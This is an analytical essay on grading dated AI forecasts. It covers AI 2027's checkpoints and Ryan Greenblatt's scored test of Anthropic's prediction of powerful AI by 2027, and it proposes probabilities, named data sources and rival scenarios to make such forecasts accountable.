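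Someone can expect AGI late without expecting test scores to rise slowly if they think the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do at work. Epoch AI describes how well test scores reflect that ability as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. If they expect the same test scores, the results can't settle their disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

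Early checkpoints give some indirect evidence about takeoff speed. Lifland told Filan that if full coding automation comes soon, it probably took less computing power and fewer algorithmic improvements than people expected, so the steps from there to superintelligence would probably take less too. A scenario being on schedule in 2026 would therefore make a fast takeoff somewhat more likely, but only if you accept that the same uncertainty drives both the timeline and takeoff speed.

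The AI Futures Project expected this limit. In February 2026 the group listed the figures it would track and guessed that it would be "difficult to be highly confident by the end of 2026" about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. The group did become confident in November, mainly because of METR's estimate of something close to uplift, the quantity in the table's last row, and not because a string of public checkpoints had been met.

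### When "slower" becomes "wrong"

The pace method applies only while events are roughly on track. The AI Futures Project contrasts this with events "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it never said what that would look like.

Without a rule for when a late prediction counts as wrong, graders can describe almost any shortfall as a slower pace. The pace calculation fails only if a quantity falls or the event can no longer happen, so a scenario can be very late without ever being graded wrong.

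If reality is following the scenario more slowly, different measures should be late by about the same factor. A rule set in April 2025 could therefore have counted reality as departing from the scenario if most measures had a pace less than half or more than double the median. The five main 2025 claims outside computing power had paces of 0.17, 0.19, 0.44, 1.04 and 1.1, using the corrected time horizon curve. The median is 0.44, and the other four fall outside the range from 0.22 to 0.88.

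This calculation isn't a fair verdict on AI 2027, because anyone choosing the rule now can see the results. A flawed test and a revised starting point also explain two of the low paces. But the calculation shows that a test for veering off was available, and that the scenario wouldn't have passed it easily.

A rule could also have named events. One could be test scores rising for a year while measured speed-ups at work stay flat, which is roughly what Naam and Newman suspect is happening. Another could be China's failure to merge its AI projects. The authors counted that as a miss, but they didn't say how many such misses would mean that the geopolitical half of the scenario had diverged from events.

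### The authors' record and the cost of a year in the title

The authors did publish their misses. They also apologised for the faulty graph, paid critics who found errors, and moved their dates in both directions.

Few forecasters publish so much that others can use against them. Some of this openness comes from the authors' character rather than the dates, but the dates committed them to specific claims that could prove wrong and gave critics such as titotal a reason to read the code.

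The year in the title had drawbacks. Lifland told Filan that the name contributed to readers concentrating on the timing of AGI more than the team had anticipated. Some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. *My AI predictions for 2027*, a critical LessWrong post, opens with its author imagining gloating over eggnog at Christmas 2027 about having been right. Someone on the AI 2027 side replied that if the critic's point was that things would take longer than 2027, "we actually all agree on that".

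So the critic and the authors had spent effort disagreeing over a date that neither side expected. The exchange looks worse now that the authors have come to agree with the year in the title. But the critic did write a dated rival forecast, as the AI 2027 team had hoped readers would. Lifland also thinks that many readers drew the right lesson, that AGI could arrive quickly.

Forecasters may also feel pressure to defend a famous date, and "After All" in the November subtitle reads a little like relief. But for most of 2025 these forecasters moved away from the date in their title, even though doing so hurt their reputation somewhat, so the pressure can't have been very strong.

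Nardo argues that the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts are less precise than the 2021 essay, although a team now spends months on them. The essay described one world, while the newer work gives wide ranges of dates and separate forecasts depending on whether companies coordinate to slow down. Nardo thinks this is because politics now matters more and is harder to predict, so the loss of precision may be an honest response to uncertainty.

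### Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's forecast

There is a middle course between a full story and a bare signpost, which is to take one dated claim and fix in advance what would count as failure. Ryan Greenblatt did this for Anthropic's forecast in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

The company had described powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt turned this into three abilities: doing all or virtually all of the work of AI research without human help, doing the same for the remote part of scientific research at any one company in most relevant fields, and doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He wrote that the prediction is clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the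 start of July 2027.

Greenblatt also had to guess what probability Anthropic had in mind. The company had written "we expect" in one place and "could emerge as soon as" in another, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier written that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 but could take much longer. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant about 50%, and put his own estimate at about 6%.

These two probabilities make the forecasts scoreable. Anthropic's Brier score on this question will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives by July 2027, while Greenblatt's will be 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does. A failure of Anthropic's forecast would move even odds between the two forecasters only to 65:35 in Greenblatt's favour, since someone who says 50% expects to be wrong half the time. Greenblatt accepted this, and asked only that supporters of Anthropic's forecast admit the failure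 and update.

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027, so he worked out what should happen before then. Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions. One exception was Amodei's claim in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Greenblatt thought hadn't come true. He added that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure because it has no clear relationship to how much more work gets done.

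So he borrowed a path from AI 2027. In October 2025 he judged that the real world was about where the scenario had been in June 2025. In the scenario, his version of powerful AI arrives in September 2027, 27 months after that point. He compressed those 27 months into the 17 months before March 2027, about 60% of their original length.

| Date | What should be happening if Anthropic is right |
|---|---|
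| March 2026 | Engineers at AI companies work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
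| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

He expected December 2026 to look like the row for March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast. His forecast and the reconstructed one diverge within months, so the intermediate rows are much more useful for distinguishing between forecasts than most of AI 2027's checkpoints.

Greenblatt also wrote down how he would change his mind. If June 2026 matched its row in the table, he would put the chance of fully automated AI research before May 2027 at about 20%, and the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 15%. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the table, he would move his forecast earlier, and he thought Anthropic should move its forecast later. A commitment like this lets readers check the forecaster's reaction as well as the forecast, which a date alone does not.

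The June 2026 checkpoint was hard to grade. In April, Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made their coding 4 times as fast, which would exceed the figure in the June row. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2, and Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour was 1.7, both well below that figure. Greenblatt had warned that engineers' speed-up might be hard to settle. As of 5 December, public evidence doesn't show that any company has reached the December stage.

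His own forecast has been too slow in places. He extrapolated METR's trend to an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026, and AI passed that in April. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published the same month, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

In that post, he explained his mistake. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about 4 times as long on large programming jobs that need few new ideas and have easily checked results as on METR's test. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly well over 100 times. AI can write tests for such a job and keep improving its work until it passes them, so its errors don't accumulate. He also reported evidence the other way, including that AI's research judgement was still poor and was improving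 more slowly.

He moved in the direction he had promised within six months. The weak point of his approach is that Anthropic never endorsed his definitions, his 50% figure or his table. If the intermediate rows fail, the company can say he reconstructed its view wrongly.

### Features that would help

Adding probabilities is the easiest way to make the next dated scenario more accountable. Probabilities might have prevented the newspapers' mistake about how confident the authors were in 2027, and they would have distinguished firm predictions from details that filled out the story before any checkpoint came due. AI 2027 already had a side panel of numbers next to the story, so probabilities for the main checkpoints could have gone there without interrupting it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast that included this information with just two percentiles. Its author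 had forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours early in the year, the forecast looked too low, and its author could use the percentiles to judge roughly how surprising that was.

Naming a data source for each checkpoint would have avoided several arguments. Graders disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% or 80%, whether the leading company was OpenAI or Anthropic, and which survey should measure public concern. They can't clearly mark "AI has started to take jobs" because the claim came with no statistic. The State of AI Report's thresholds show that a forecaster can name sources and still write about takeovers and trade wars. A source will sometimes become unreliable, as SWE-bench Verified arguably did, so the author should name a backup or say that the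 claim is void in that case.

Outside graders matter most for vague claims. Kurzweil gave himself 86% for his 2009 predictions, while volunteers gave him 42% and 30%. Nobody outside the AI Futures Project checked its verdicts on the 2025 claims that had no numbers. But outsiders make mistakes too, as Newman's description of the 17% figure showed, so they need a fixed list of claims and a chance to hear from the author before they publish. To grade claims about research uplift, they also need access to company data and permission to publish what they find. METR got the data but only partial permission to publish.

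Rival scenarios would do the most to help checkpoints distinguish between opposing views, but they are also what published scenarios most often lack. AI 2027's prizes for alternative scenarios produced little that excited its team. If Newman is right that opposing views predict nearly the same things until very advanced AI arrives, anyone writing a useful rival would start by looking for earlier events on which the views differ. Both sides would assign probabilities to the same twenty or so checkpoints, discard those where they differ by less than, say, 20 percentage points, and publish the rest before the first one comes due.
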